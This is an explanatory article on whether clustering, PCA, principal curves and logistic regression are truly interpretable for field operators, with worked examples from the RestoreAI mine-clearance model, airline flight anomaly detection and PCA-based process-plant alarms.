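# Interpretability of Logistic Regression, PCA, Clustering and Principal Curves in Safety-Critical Field Decisions

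## Mine clearance and what it means to understand a model

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a statistical model gets from its inputs to its output. It matters a good deal to field operators, who act on a model's output on site and bear the consequences of its errors. A field operator might be a deminer choosing which strip of ground to search next, or a forecaster on night duty deciding whether to warn people in a valley of a debris flow. Engineers who build models for such people often pick old, simple methods. Clustering sorts data points into groups that lie close together. Principal component analysis (PCA) draws a straight line through a group of points, along the direction in which they spread out most, and a principal curve is a similar line that may bend. Logistic regression converts measurements into a probability. The usual argument for these methods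 is that the operator can inspect the calculation and, where it looks wrong, override it by acting against it.

Mine clearance is a useful case for examining that argument because a wrong decision can kill someone, and one research group has built a demining system from exactly these methods.

### From suspected land to safe land

Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as cited in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 5,078 of the casualties were civilians. Myanmar had the most casualties (1,891), followed by Syria (1,602), where the toll rose by more than half as refugees went home to contaminated land, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). At least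 65 states have confirmed or suspected contamination, and less land was declared safe in 2025 than the year before.

Humanitarian demining aims to give land back to the people who live on it. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases, taken from international standards. In the non-technical survey, staff of a demining organisation gather official records and interview residents, without sending detection equipment into the area. Experts who know the territory then judge where mines may lie and mark out the suspected ground. In the technical survey, teams go in with detectors, machines or animals to confirm or rule out the suspicion. In clearance, deminers search all of the confirmed ground and remove what they find. As they work, they repeatedly decide where to search next, while officials at a higher level decide which areas receive a team. In Ukraine, the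 National Mine Action Authority, meeting under a deputy defence minister, approved the draft plan for 2026 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine transitions to digital planning for humanitarian demining*).

Mine clearance is slow, and most of the time is spent on ground that contains no mines. *RestoreAI* (Kischelewski, Guedj and Wahl, 2025) cites a rate of about 60 square metres per deminer per day, and less in difficult terrain. It also cites a median of 67.5 deminer-days for each mine found, and some teams have spent more than a year on each one.

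The state programme Demine Ukraine counts more than 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine as contaminated, an area about the size of Greece, and nearly 42,000 as already made safe, according to The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*. The military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026, according to *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026). At that rate, clearing the contaminated land would take about 800 years. Olena Pareniuk, a radiobiologist who leads the development of Ukraine's system for ranking land, objects to such calculations in LB.ua's *Наша система дорого коштує* (2026). She says the figure of "700 years" began to circulate after someone multiplied the whole suspected area by a standard clearance time per hectare.

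Her objection is fair. Survey teams can release land without clearing it, and they almost certainly account for most of the 42,000 square kilometres, since clearing that area at September's pace would have taken some 260 years. The largest savings therefore come from judging correctly where the mines are and are not. Statistical models are meant to support that judgement.

A mine survey can go wrong in two ways, with very different consequences. If it marks clean ground as dangerous, a team wastes its time, since a square 25 metres on a side takes one deminer about ten days. If it marks mined ground as clean, a farmer or a child may step on a mine after the authorities have handed the land back, so Dulce Rubio and colleagues treat the missed mine as the graver error. Accuracy counts both errors equally. Only 1.6 percent of the grid cells in their data from Antioquia, in Colombia, counted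 as hazardous, so a model that labelled every cell clean would be 98.4 percent accurate and miss every mine. False alarms still matter, though, because conventional models raise so many on such imbalanced data that teams gain little from using them.

Newer weapons make a miss more dangerous for the deminer too. The old routine was to search an area, locate a device, identify it and destroy it. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) point out in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* that some fuses now react to proximity, a magnetic field or disturbance, either at once or after a set delay. Pulling a device from a distance, the traditional precaution, no longer proves that the device is safe.

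### The AI tools that deminers have now

Much of the AI now used in mine clearance looks for mines in images. The HALO Trust, the largest international mine-clearance organisation, runs image recognition on drone photographs in Ukraine with an accuracy of around 70 percent, according to The Straits Times. That figure does not separate missed mines from false alarms. Tests elsewhere suggest that unfamiliar ground is the main difficulty. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi et al., 2026) compared 35 versions of image detectors on photographs of replica mines lying on the surface. After training on scenes from Italy, the best detector found 67.5 percent of the mines in scenes from the United States. Ordinary photographs also cannot show anything under the soil. Ukraine's state emergency services fly drones but cannot yet analyse the images with AI, according to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența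 artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*.

Other tools rank land, including Ukraine's GRIT (Ground Rehabilitation through Innovation Technologies), which uses software from the American company Palantir to compare plots by the expected benefits of releasing them. *Returning safe territories for life and development* (2025) includes an example from Ihor Bezkaravainyi, a deputy economy minister, in which a suspected area of about 6 hectares can block 137 plots totalling more than 200 hectares, because owners will not farm a plot if part of it may contain explosives. Clearing the 6 hectares frees all the plots. According to LB.ua, planners first used GRIT for the 2026 season, to schedule 5,000 hectares of farmland in six regions. In uses like these, GRIT helps officials choose a field but does not show where the mines in it are.

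RELand, a system by Dulce Rubio and colleagues, comes closer to answering that question. It estimates the risk of mines in cells 500 metres on a side, using features (measured inputs) such as the distance to coca crops or past mine incidents. The team built it for the non-technical survey and began a pilot with a demining organisation in two areas of Colombia. Its cells are still far too large to guide a deminer's next step.

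### RestoreAI and the claim about overruling

RestoreAI works at that smaller scale and combines supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers, such as patches of ground where a search has shown whether there was a mine. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without known answers. RestoreAI starts with the recorded coordinates of mines that deminers have already found. A clustering method groups mines that lie close together, and PCA or a principal curve then draws a line through each cluster, on the reasoning that soldiers seldom lay mines at random. A grid divides the area into tiles of 25 by 25 metres. Logistic regression then uses two features, a tile's distance from the line and its distance along the line from the middle of the cluster, to estimate the probability that the tile holds a mine. Where there are several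 lines, the system combines the risks calculated from each.

The clustering and the line-drawing are unsupervised and use finds from the field being cleared, so a deminer can lay the line over a map of mines that their own team has dug up. Logistic regression is supervised and is fitted to records of other minefields, which the deminer has probably never seen.

Kischelewski and colleagues make the strong claim that this design's transparency allows deminers in the field to "understand, interpret, and ultimately overrule the predictions", which could matter when a prediction is unrealistic. They reason that anyone can read the weights that logistic regression attaches to its features, and that a plot can show the clusters and the lines.

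Both grounds concern the method rather than the deminers who would use it. The researchers tested RestoreAI in a computer simulation, where it found mines faster than a row-by-row search. Once the program had a pattern to work from, its virtual deminer always moved to the reachable tile with the highest risk, so no one ever overruled the program. The researchers describe RestoreAI as not yet a system for end users. Their claim about people is a reasonable hope, which they inferred from the simplicity of the mathematics.

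How much an override matters also depends on how the risk map is used. The virtual deminer eventually searched every tile, so an underestimated risk could only delay a discovery. But Kischelewski and colleagues also present RestoreAI as a way to estimate the remaining risk before the authorities release land. In that case, an underestimate could leave a mine under somebody's field, and the operator's ability to override it would be one of the last safeguards.

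### Three senses of "interpretable"

Whether a deminer can understand RestoreAI depends on what it means to understand a model, and researchers have not agreed on that. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton observed that people use "interpretability" for quite different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning of its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that fitted it, for instance by having a proof that the procedure arrives at a single best answer.

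RestoreAI meets some of the criteria on this list better than others. A deminer with a pocket calculator and three fitted numbers could reproduce the risk for one tile and one straight line. But the simulated field had 1,260 tiles, and the program recalculated the risks after every 25 it cleared, so nobody would work out the full map by hand. The parts do have meanings, since a deminer can pace out a distance in metres from a row of mines. PCA has an exact solution, whereas the routine for fitting principal curves has no proof that it will settle on an answer, although Kischelewski and colleagues report that it performs well in experiments. Lipton also warned against relying on the type of model alone, because a linear model with a great many features can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

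Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) distinguishes inherently interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, from models that nobody can follow and that are explained afterwards, often by a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original in every case, it could replace the original. If an explanation agrees with the original in nine cases out of ten, it misdescribes the tenth, and the operator cannot tell which case that is. Rudin also argues that choosing an interpretable model need not reduce accuracy. RestoreAI is the kind of model she recommends, because the line on the map is the same line that the program uses.

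### A test in place of intuition

Neither scheme gives a regulator a way to check a developer's claim that a model is interpretable. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a criterion that should. It assumes that every explanation has an audience and a purpose, so an explanation that works for a statistician may be useless to a patient. To apply the test, the developer draws the model as a network of calculations, with arrows showing which numbers pass between them, and divides the network into pieces. For each piece, the developer states what it does and gives evidence that the statement is true of the model, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the piece. The developer does the same wherever pieces combine, until a final statement covers the whole model from input to output. If the audience can understand and verify all of these statements,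 the model is inherently explainable, the paper's term for much the same property that Rudin had in mind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still have another kind of explanation.

Understanding a model depends mostly on being able to explain how its pieces combine. In a regression with five features, each feature adds its own contribution, and most people can use the explanation that these five contributions add up. The pieces of a regression with 10,000 features are just as easy to describe one by one, but saying that 10,000 contributions add up doesn't help anyone see why a prediction was high. Unless the features fall into meaningful groups, such a model most likely fails this requirement. Most dense neural networks probably can't be understood either, because it is hard to find pieces that can be described. Even a small network with four inputs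 and two layers of 16 units has 336 connections, which allow more than 10<sup>101</sup> candidate pieces, with no indication of which ones do anything describable.

Merry and colleagues worked through one real model in full, PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. They wrote a statement for each of its 12 predictors, four more for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. They wrote the explanation for academics in computing, and no doctor had to use it on a patient. Its evaluation was not fully independent, because they checked it themselves and count its acceptance by the paper's readers as evidence in its favour.

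By this standard, RestoreAI would probably pass for an audience of statisticians, since it has few parts and they run in sequence. Only deminers can say whether it would pass for them. RELand is a harder case. Its title calls it "interpretable", but it is a neural network that ranks features by their overall importance. Merry and colleagues hold that such a ranking is not an explanation by itself, because it doesn't show how the model uses the features. They also caution that a model "can be inherently explainable but wrong", since their test uses evidence about the model's behaviour and not about the world. This applies to simple models as much as to any other.

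### What an operator may want to know

That caution distinguishes three goals that the phrase "understand, interpret, and ultimately overrule" combines. An operator may want to predict the model's output, to know why the model produced a particular output, or to know when an output is wrong.

Suppose a row of finds runs north and stops at a drainage ditch. The fitted line continues across the ditch, so the tiles beyond it receive a high risk. A deminer who has learned that tiles near the line score high could have predicted this and, with the map and the weights, could explain it by their short distance from the line. Whether there are mines beyond the ditch depends on whether the soldiers who laid the row crossed it, and no feature in the model records this. A villager might remember, but until someone asks, the deminer has no grounds for an override, even with a perfect understanding of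 the calculation.

Sometimes an operator can spot an error without understanding the model, such as a high risk on a tile in the middle of a lake. The more dangerous error, a low risk on a mined tile, is much harder to catch because the tile looks like every other low-risk tile. Knowing how the model works helps here. RestoreAI looks only for lines and curves, and Kischelewski and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recognise the round clusters that mines form when an aircraft scatters them. A deminer who knows this, and who hears from residents that aircraft dropped mines on the area, has good reason to distrust the low risks on the map.

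## Clustering: how separate finds become one group

RestoreAI draws a separate line through each cluster of finds, so a grouping error affects every later step. It draws one line for two rows of mines if it puts them in the same cluster, and two short lines for one long row if it splits that row between clusters. Clustering is also the step a deminer can check most easily, with a map and a ruler.

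### Building a cluster from a radius and a count

Kischelewski and colleagues group the finds with DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise), which Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a point and count the points within the radius, including the point itself. If the count reaches the minimum, the point is a core point and starts a cluster.
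2. Add every point within the radius of that core point.
3. If an added point is also a core point, add its neighbours too, and continue until no new points come in.
4. Move to a core point that has no cluster yet and repeat.

A non-core point within reach of a core point joins the cluster, but the cluster does not grow further through it. A point out of reach of every core point is noise and belongs to no cluster.

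Suppose a team has found mines at 0, 40, 80, 120, 210 and 250 metres along a track, and runs DBSCAN with a radius of 50 metres and a minimum of three points. The finds at 40 and 80 metres each have a neighbour within the radius on both sides, so they are core points, and the finds at 0 and 120 metres join their cluster. The finds at 210 and 250 metres are within 50 metres only of each other, so DBSCAN labels these two real mines as noise and they are left out of the calculation.

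RestoreAI avoids this by setting the minimum to one. Each find counts as its own neighbour, so every find is a core point and nothing is noise. Two finds then belong together if a person could get from one to the other by stepping from find to find, with no step longer than the radius. Kischelewski and colleagues chose this setting because mines often lie at equal distances along a line or curve. As a side effect, an isolated find becomes its own cluster, although a single point gives no direction for a line.

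The gaps along the track are 40, 40, 40, 90 and 40 metres. With a radius of 50 or 75 metres, the 90-metre gap breaks the chain and leaves a cluster of four finds and a cluster of two. With a radius of 100 metres, all six form one cluster. A single find can change the clusters in a chain like this. If the team finds another mine at 165 metres, it splits the 90-metre gap into two gaps of 45 metres, and even a radius of 50 metres gives one cluster. That grouping may be right, but a mine carried there by floodwater would have the same effect.

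Discarding noise makes more sense when many of the points are not mines. In the 1990s the statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues worked on finding minefields in images from reconnaissance aircraft that also showed many harmless objects. Byers and Raftery's *Nearest-neighbor clutter removal for estimating features in spatial point processes* (1998) used the distance from each object to its near neighbours to separate densely packed objects from scattered clutter. Raftery later combined clustering with principal curves. RestoreAI's points are all real mines, so there is good reason to keep every one.

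### What a deminer can check on the map

On a map that colours each cluster differently, a deminer can see which finds the program grouped together and measure the gap that determined the grouping. In the example, the grouping depends entirely on the 90 metres between the fourth and fifth finds.

The map does not show how the radius was chosen. Kischelewski and colleagues tried 50, 75 and 100 metres on two training minefields with 166 mines between them. For each version of the program, they kept the radius that let the virtual deminer find mines soonest. That was 100 metres for the version with straight lines, 50 for the version with curves, and 75 for a version with curves that also uses expert estimates of risk. Given the same six finds, the straight-line version would produce one cluster and the other two versions would produce two. Two of the three chosen values are at the ends of the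 tested range, so a radius outside it might have worked better. Search speed is also only indirect evidence that the clusters match how soldiers laid the mines. Kischelewski and colleagues suggest that the radius could instead come from expert knowledge or other minefield records.

The choice between one cluster and two changes the features in the risk calculation, because one of them is a tile's distance along the line from the middle of the nearest cluster. If all six finds form one cluster, its middle is at 117 metres, and a tile at 330 metres is 213 metres away. If there are two clusters, the middle of the nearer one is at 230 metres, so the same tile is only 100 metres away.

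The clustering also takes no account of where the team has searched. A 90-metre gap that deminers have cleared without finding anything counts the same as one that nobody has entered. The deminer knows which it is, and that knowledge is a good reason to override the grouping. If nobody has searched the gap, nobody can tell from the distances alone whether the six finds belong to one long row with undiscovered mines in the middle or to two rows with a safe passage between them.

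### Choosing the number of clusters instead

K-means, probably the best-known clustering method, needs the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. The usual procedure places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between each point and its centre.

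With *k* set to two, the best k-means solution for the track matches DBSCAN's at 50 metres. With *k* set to three, the best solution is three pairs, which splits the evenly spaced row of four in half. The sum of squared distances falls from 8,800 to 2,400 square metres, but this is not evidence for a third group, because a larger *k* almost always lowers the sum.

K-means also favours compact clusters, and a row of mines is long and thin. If two parallel rows lie 110 metres apart, each with ten mines at intervals of 40 metres, all three of RestoreAI's radii keep the rows separate. K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from the mines to their cluster centres. With two clusters, grouping the mines by row makes that sum more than twice as large as cutting both rows across the middle and joining the facing halves. A line through either of those joined clusters would run between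 the rows, through ground where there may be no mines.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

It would help if mathematics could identify the correct method. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can satisfy three conditions that each seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: every possible way of dividing up the points is the result for some set of distances.
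- Consistency: moving points in the same cluster closer together, and points in different clusters further apart, leaves the clusters unchanged.

The theorem applies to methods that return a single division of the points, as RestoreAI's does. RestoreAI's method satisfies richness and consistency but fails scale invariance. If the gaps along the track were three times as long, each find would form its own group at all three radii. For mines this is probably the right condition to give up, because the distance between two mines in metres reflects how soldiers laid them. K-means with a fixed *k* fails richness because it always returns *k* clusters.

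Consistency is the most disputed condition, for reasons that Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) set out in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. Suppose a method has put all six finds into one cluster. If the first four finds then move closer together until they span three metres, and the last two until they are one metre apart, while the 90-metre gap stays the same, every distance within the cluster has shrunk or stayed the same. Consistency therefore requires the method to return one cluster, although anybody looking at the map would see two.

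Kuroda and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears if a method returns a hierarchy, in which small clusters sit inside larger ones. The four finds and the two finds can then form separate clusters within a cluster of six. Infinitely many hierarchical methods satisfy versions of all three conditions. Their results can differ, but all of them include the clusters that are separated widely enough from everything else.

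One of these methods is a form of single linkage, which joins the closest groups first. It applies the same stepping rule as RestoreAI, but at every radius at once. On the track, it joins the finds into a group of four and a group of two at 40 metres, then joins those two groups at 90. A deminer shown these results would see that the grouping changes only at those two radii, so choosing between 50 and 75 metres makes no difference. However, standard versions join exactly two groups at a time, so they have to break ties when several gaps are equal, as they are here. Kuroda and colleagues proved that any method restricted to such two-way joins can give different results when the same points are relabelled.

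The theorem means that somebody has to choose which condition to give up, and the operator should know which one they chose. This does not make clustering arbitrary, and the choice matters least where the gaps between groups are much larger than the gaps within them.

### Explaining clusters with a small tree

A map is enough to explain clusters when the data are two coordinates, but not when there are dozens of features and k-means may put a point in a cluster because of slight differences in all of them. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed replacing such clusters with a small decision tree. Each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether the airspeed is above 150 knots, and each of the tree's *k* end points is a cluster. Explaining why a point belongs to its cluster therefore takes at most *k*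 − 1 comparisons.

The paper's algorithm builds the tree by starting from an ordinary clustering and repeatedly choosing the cut that separates the fewest points from their original centres. Standard decision-tree algorithms can do very badly here. One example in the paper has two dense clouds of 500 points each and a distant third cluster of just two points. A standard algorithm first separates the two clouds, because that sorts the most points, but the same cut also splits the distant pair. The tree can have only three end points, so at least one of the pair has to share a cluster with a faraway cloud. The better tree avoids this by separating the pair from the clouds first.

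Clusters made by straight cuts on single features can fit the data less well than the original clusters, and researchers call the increase in cost the price of explainability. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the best single cut has a k-means cost at most four times that of the best unrestricted clustering. For more than two, their upper bound on this ratio grows with the square of the number of clusters.

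Later work narrowed the bounds. K-medians adds up plain distances along each feature, where k-means adds up squared distances. In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) analysed a k-medians procedure that picks cuts at random from those that separate at least two centres. They proved that its expected total distance is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)) times the original, or about 3.1 times for five clusters. For large *k* this factor is close to the natural logarithm of *k*, and no procedure can do substantially better in the worst case. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* that an AI research agent has since proved that a procedure without randomness can match this bound when the number of clusters or features is fixed. For k-means, the summed squared distance grows in the worst case by a factor between a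 multiple of *k* and a multiple of *k* ln ln *k*, which *SpEx* (2025) still gave as the best known result.

These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often allow a good tree. More elaborate trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but *SpEx* points out that they are arguably harder to understand.

The tree is an inherently interpretable model if the system uses the tree's clusters. If the system instead keeps the k-means clusters and shows the operator the tree only as a commentary, Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies. A tree is of little use for a minefield anyway, because a diagonal row is easy to see on a map but awkward to describe with north–south and east–west cuts.

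### Pilots review unusual flights

We have little evidence on how well clusters match what experienced operators consider important. Some of the best comes from aviation. Airlines routinely search flight recorder data for exceedances, where a measurement such as airspeed passes a preset limit. This finds only problems that someone anticipated. Li (2013), in *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, developed ClusterAD to find other problems.

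One version of ClusterAD turns each landing approach into a single point and runs DBSCAN on the points. In a first test on 365 Boeing 777 flights, 69 measurements at 91 moments gave 6,279 numbers per approach, which PCA reduced to 95. DBSCAN labels points outside every cluster as noise, and these are the unusual approaches the user is looking for. Li set the radius so that a chosen share of flights would fall outside the clusters, so the number of "abnormal" flights reflected the user's choice rather than a finding about the airline. A second version groups individual moments of a flight with a different clustering method.

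Li then applied both versions to 10,528 Airbus A320 flights and set each to flag the most unusual 0.5 percent. Together they flagged 88 flights. Li selected 16 to represent the different patterns. Four airline pilots with more than 48,600 combined flying hours judged whether each of the 16 was abnormal and whether it was hazardous.

Li reports the pilots' judgements for each flight but does not total the flights that mattered operationally. All four pilots considered at least two of the 16 flights both abnormal and hazardous. In one of these flights, the aircraft came in high and fast, descending at almost 4,000 feet per minute at one point, with its engines idling until shortly before touchdown. All four considered at least two others normal. ClusterAD had flagged one of these because cold weather had raised the air pressure. Another had an uncommon pattern of engine thrust, which one pilot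 called a very good way to save fuel and reduce noise.

The pilots disagreed about many of the rest. Their agreement about abnormality, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.38 for flights that both versions flagged, 0.27 for those that only the DBSCAN version flagged, and 0.04 for those that only the other version flagged. The test itself may have caused part of the disagreement, because the pilots saw the same flight in different graphical displays. The 16 flights were also hand-picked, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all 88 deserved attention. They do show that ClusterAD can find dangerous approaches and that some of what it flags is harmless.

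ClusterAD also missed many known problems. In a separate set of 25,519 flights, Li had each version flag the most unusual 10 percent. The DBSCAN version caught 30 percent of the flights with the most serious exceedances, and the second version caught 70 percent. Some misses are expected because ClusterAD flags rare flights. If enough crews make the same mistake, their flights may form their own cluster and pass as normal.

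A later review, *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), adds that ClusterAD misses flights that are unusual only relative to their own cluster. The review favours a method based on the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a flight with the density around its neighbours. On real flight data, this method needed less tuning and raised fewer false alarms.

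### Names, and whether a cluster survives a second look

The pilots could contradict ClusterAD because they looked at the flights themselves. Clusters are harder to contradict once they have names. Khanfar and colleagues, for example, used k-means to sort driving behaviour into "conservative", "standard" and "aggressive" types. K-means with three clusters will return three groups from any varied set of drivers, even if their behaviour varies evenly from cautious to reckless. The names make the groups seem like distinct kinds of driver, and a manager who reads "aggressive" in a file is unlikely to ask where the boundary was or who chose to use three clusters.

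In *An interpretable clustering approach to safety climate analysis*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2023) cite that work as one of several safety studies that relied on a single algorithm. They also warn that researchers often interpret clusters from simple descriptive statistics, which leaves room for subjective judgement. In their own study, they used five algorithms, including DBSCAN and k-means, to group 7,075 American truck drivers by how the drivers saw their employers' commitment to safety. They then trained a second model to predict each driver's cluster and measured which survey factors it relied on most. Comparing algorithms is a useful check on the grouping. The second model is a weaker check, because it predicts the clusters from the same answers that produced them and could do this well even if the boundaries were arbitrary.

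In a minefield, cluster names such as "row A" and "the end of row A" are risky. If the program splits the finds on the track into two clusters and somebody labels them as two rows, the 90 metres between them begins to look like a gap that soldiers left on purpose. A neutral label, such as "finds within 75 metres of each other", shows the rule used to group the finds.

Another check is to refit the clusters on slightly different data and see which ones reappear. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original points, allowing repeats, and then count how often two points end up in the same cluster. With six finds, any given find is missing from about a third of the bootstrap samples. Chains are vulnerable to this because removing one find from the middle of a row doubles the gap there.

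Leaving out one find at a time is a milder test, and it reflects field conditions, since a team may not have found one of the mines yet. With a radius of 75 metres, the track still divides into two clusters in four of the six cases. The exceptions are the finds at 40 and 80 metres, because the first row splits without either of them. With a radius of 100 metres, the finds still form a single cluster in four of the six cases, but not without the find at 120 or 210 metres. The two groupings are equally stable, but they cannot both match how the soldiers laid the mines. To decide between them, the team would have to search the gap between the clusters or find someone who saw the mines being laid.

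## PCA: a line through the finds and an alarm in the control room

After RestoreAI groups the finds, its simplest version uses PCA to draw a straight line through each cluster. A deminer can compare that line with the finds on a map. Engineers in process plants use the same calculation to watch many sensors at once and raise an alarm when the readings no longer fit together. The plant operator gets a bar chart that seems to show which sensor is faulty, but it can point to a healthy one without any sign of the error.

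### Calculating the line

Suppose a cluster contains five finds, at (0, 0), (10, 4), (20, 11), (30, 14) and (40, 21), where the first number is metres east of a marker post and the second is metres north. Their average position, the centre of the cluster, is (20, 10). PCA subtracts the centre from each find, so the find at the post becomes (−20, −10), and summarises the results in a covariance matrix:

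| | East | North |
|---|---|---|
| East | 250 | 130 |
| North | 130 | 68.5 |

The 250 is the variance of the finds from west to east. The squared deviations in that direction add up to 1,000, and PCA divides the sum by four, one less than the number of finds. The 68.5 is the variance from south to north. The 130 is the covariance, which comes from multiplying each find's two deviations together, adding the products and again dividing by four. It is positive because the finds further east also lie further north.

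An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its component. Here the eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² − 318.5λ + 225 = 0, where 318.5 is the sum of the two variances and 225 is 250 × 68.5 − 130². The solutions are 317.8 and 0.7, so the first principal component accounts for 317.8/318.5, or 99.8 percent, of the variance. It runs 0.887 metres east for every 0.462 metres north, about 27.5 degrees north of east. The numbers 0.887 and 0.462 are the loadings, the weights of the original variables in the component.

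The same line passes as close as possible to the finds. By Pythagoras' theorem, a find's squared distance from the centre equals its squared distance along the line plus its squared distance from the line. The total doesn't depend on the line, so the direction that makes the first term largest makes the second smallest. All five finds lie within 1.1 metres of this line.

RestoreAI then describes each tile by its position relative to the line. A tile whose midpoint is at (100, 60) is 80 metres east and 50 metres north of the cluster's centre. Its progress along the line is 80 × 0.887 + 50 × 0.462, or about 94 metres. Its distance from the line is 50 × 0.887 − 80 × 0.462, or about 7 metres. A deminer could check both numbers with a map and a ruler.

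Kischelewski and colleagues use both numbers without a plus or minus sign, so a tile 94 metres east of the centre has the same progress as one 94 metres west. A deminer may know that the soldiers began the row at a road in the west, and that no mines should therefore lie beyond the road, but the features don't distinguish east from west.

### How one find can turn the line

Suppose the team then finds a sixth mine at (20, 40). It is about 28 metres from its nearest neighbour, so it joins the cluster at any of the three radii that Kischelewski and colleagues tried. The first component rotates from 27.5 to about 45.7 degrees, and its share of the variance falls to about 76 percent. At 300 metres from the centre, the rotation moves the predicted line about 94 metres sideways, nearly four tiles. One find has this much influence because PCA uses squared deviations, so a point twice as far from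 the centre counts four times as much.

A deminer would notice on the map that something is wrong. The new line passes 17 metres from the sixth find and 10 metres from the one at (40, 21), which the old line had almost touched. PCA cannot show whether the sixth mine belongs to another row, a flood moved it, or somebody wrote down the wrong coordinates.

Refitting the line with one find left out at a time shows how much it depends on any single find. With the original five finds, the angle stays between 26 and 28.5 degrees. With all six, it ranges from 27.5 to 63 degrees, depending on which find is left out. Drawing all of these lines on the map would warn the deminer much more clearly than a single line.

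The share of variance is less reliable than it looks, particularly in small clusters. Two finds always lie exactly on a line, so the share is 100 percent whether or not the soldiers laid a row. If the two are 10 metres apart and one recorded position is 2 metres off to the side, the line turns by 11 degrees and is about 59 metres off at a distance of 300 metres. Three finds scattered at random from a round normal distribution give a share above 93 percent half the time. With six such finds, more than half of the clusters reach the 76 percent in the example, so that figure is no evidence of a row. The 99.8 percent for the original five is strong evidence, since random scatter would produce a share that high in less than one in 1,000 clusters.

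RestoreAI's risk estimate uses none of this, because its two features do not record how many finds a line goes through or how well they fit it. A tile gets the same risk from a line through two finds as from a line through 20, if its position relative to the line is the same. The deminer can count the finds on the map, and a line with only two or three is a good candidate for an override.

### Two alarms for a process plant

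PCA is the most common method in fault detection for reducing many measurements to a few, according to Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024) in *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*. Engineers fit it to sensor readings from normal operation and keep the components that hold most of the variance. Each new set of readings has a position within those components and a distance from them, much as a tile has a progress along the line and a distance from it.

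Suppose a plant has three thermometers, A, B and C, at increasing distances from a heater. In a typical swing of the heater, they rise or fall together by 6, 3 and 2 degrees. If one component describes this swing, its loadings are 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, since the squares of the loadings must add up to 1. The variance along the component is 49, because 6² + 3² + 2² = 49.

Hotelling's T-squared measures how far the readings have moved along the components that the engineers kept. For each component, the program multiplies the sensors' deviations from normal by the loadings and adds up the products, which gives a score *t*. It then divides the squared score by the component's eigenvalue and adds the results:

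T² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + *t*₂²/λ₂ + …

The squared prediction error (SPE) measures what those components leave unexplained. The program uses the scores to calculate what each sensor should read, takes the difference *e* from the actual reading, and adds up the squares:

SPE = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + …

If the three thermometers rise by 18, 9 and 6 degrees, they are moving in their usual proportions, so the SPE is zero. But the swing is three times the typical size, so T-squared is 9. An operator would look for a heater running too hot. If thermometer A alone reads 4.9 degrees too high, T-squared is only 0.36, but the SPE rises to 6.37 because the usual proportions no longer hold.

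For each statistic, engineers choose a limit that normal operation should rarely exceed. The standard formulas for the SPE limit assume that the data follow a normal distribution. If the data do not, the false alarm rate can differ from the one the engineers intended.

### Which sensor caused the alarm

An alarm from 18 or 50 sensors is of little use unless the operator knows where to look. A contribution plot shows one bar for each sensor. For the SPE, the bar's height is that sensor's squared difference, *e*². Wuyts, Gins and colleagues write in *Fault Identification in Batch Processes Using Process Data or Contribution Plots* that operators and experts commonly use these plots to look for the root cause of an abnormal event. The plots are appealing partly because they need no records of earlier faults.

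When thermometer A reads 4.9 degrees too high and the others are normal, B has the tallest bar, even though A is the faulty one. The score is 4.9 × 6/7, or 4.2, which a modest general warming would also produce. Multiplying 4.2 by the loadings gives predicted rises of 3.6 degrees for A, 1.8 for B and 1.2 for C. The actual readings differ from these by +1.3, −1.8 and −1.2, and the squares of those differences are 1.69, 3.24 and 1.44. B looks too cold because the fault in A has raised the reading that the model predicts for B.

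Engineers call this smearing, because a fault in one sensor spreads to the bars of the healthy ones. According to its published summary, *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* builds on a demonstration of the effect by Westerhuis and colleagues in 2000. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues examined smearing in three general methods of calculating contributions and warned that a plot may highlight unaffected variables and obscure faulty ones.

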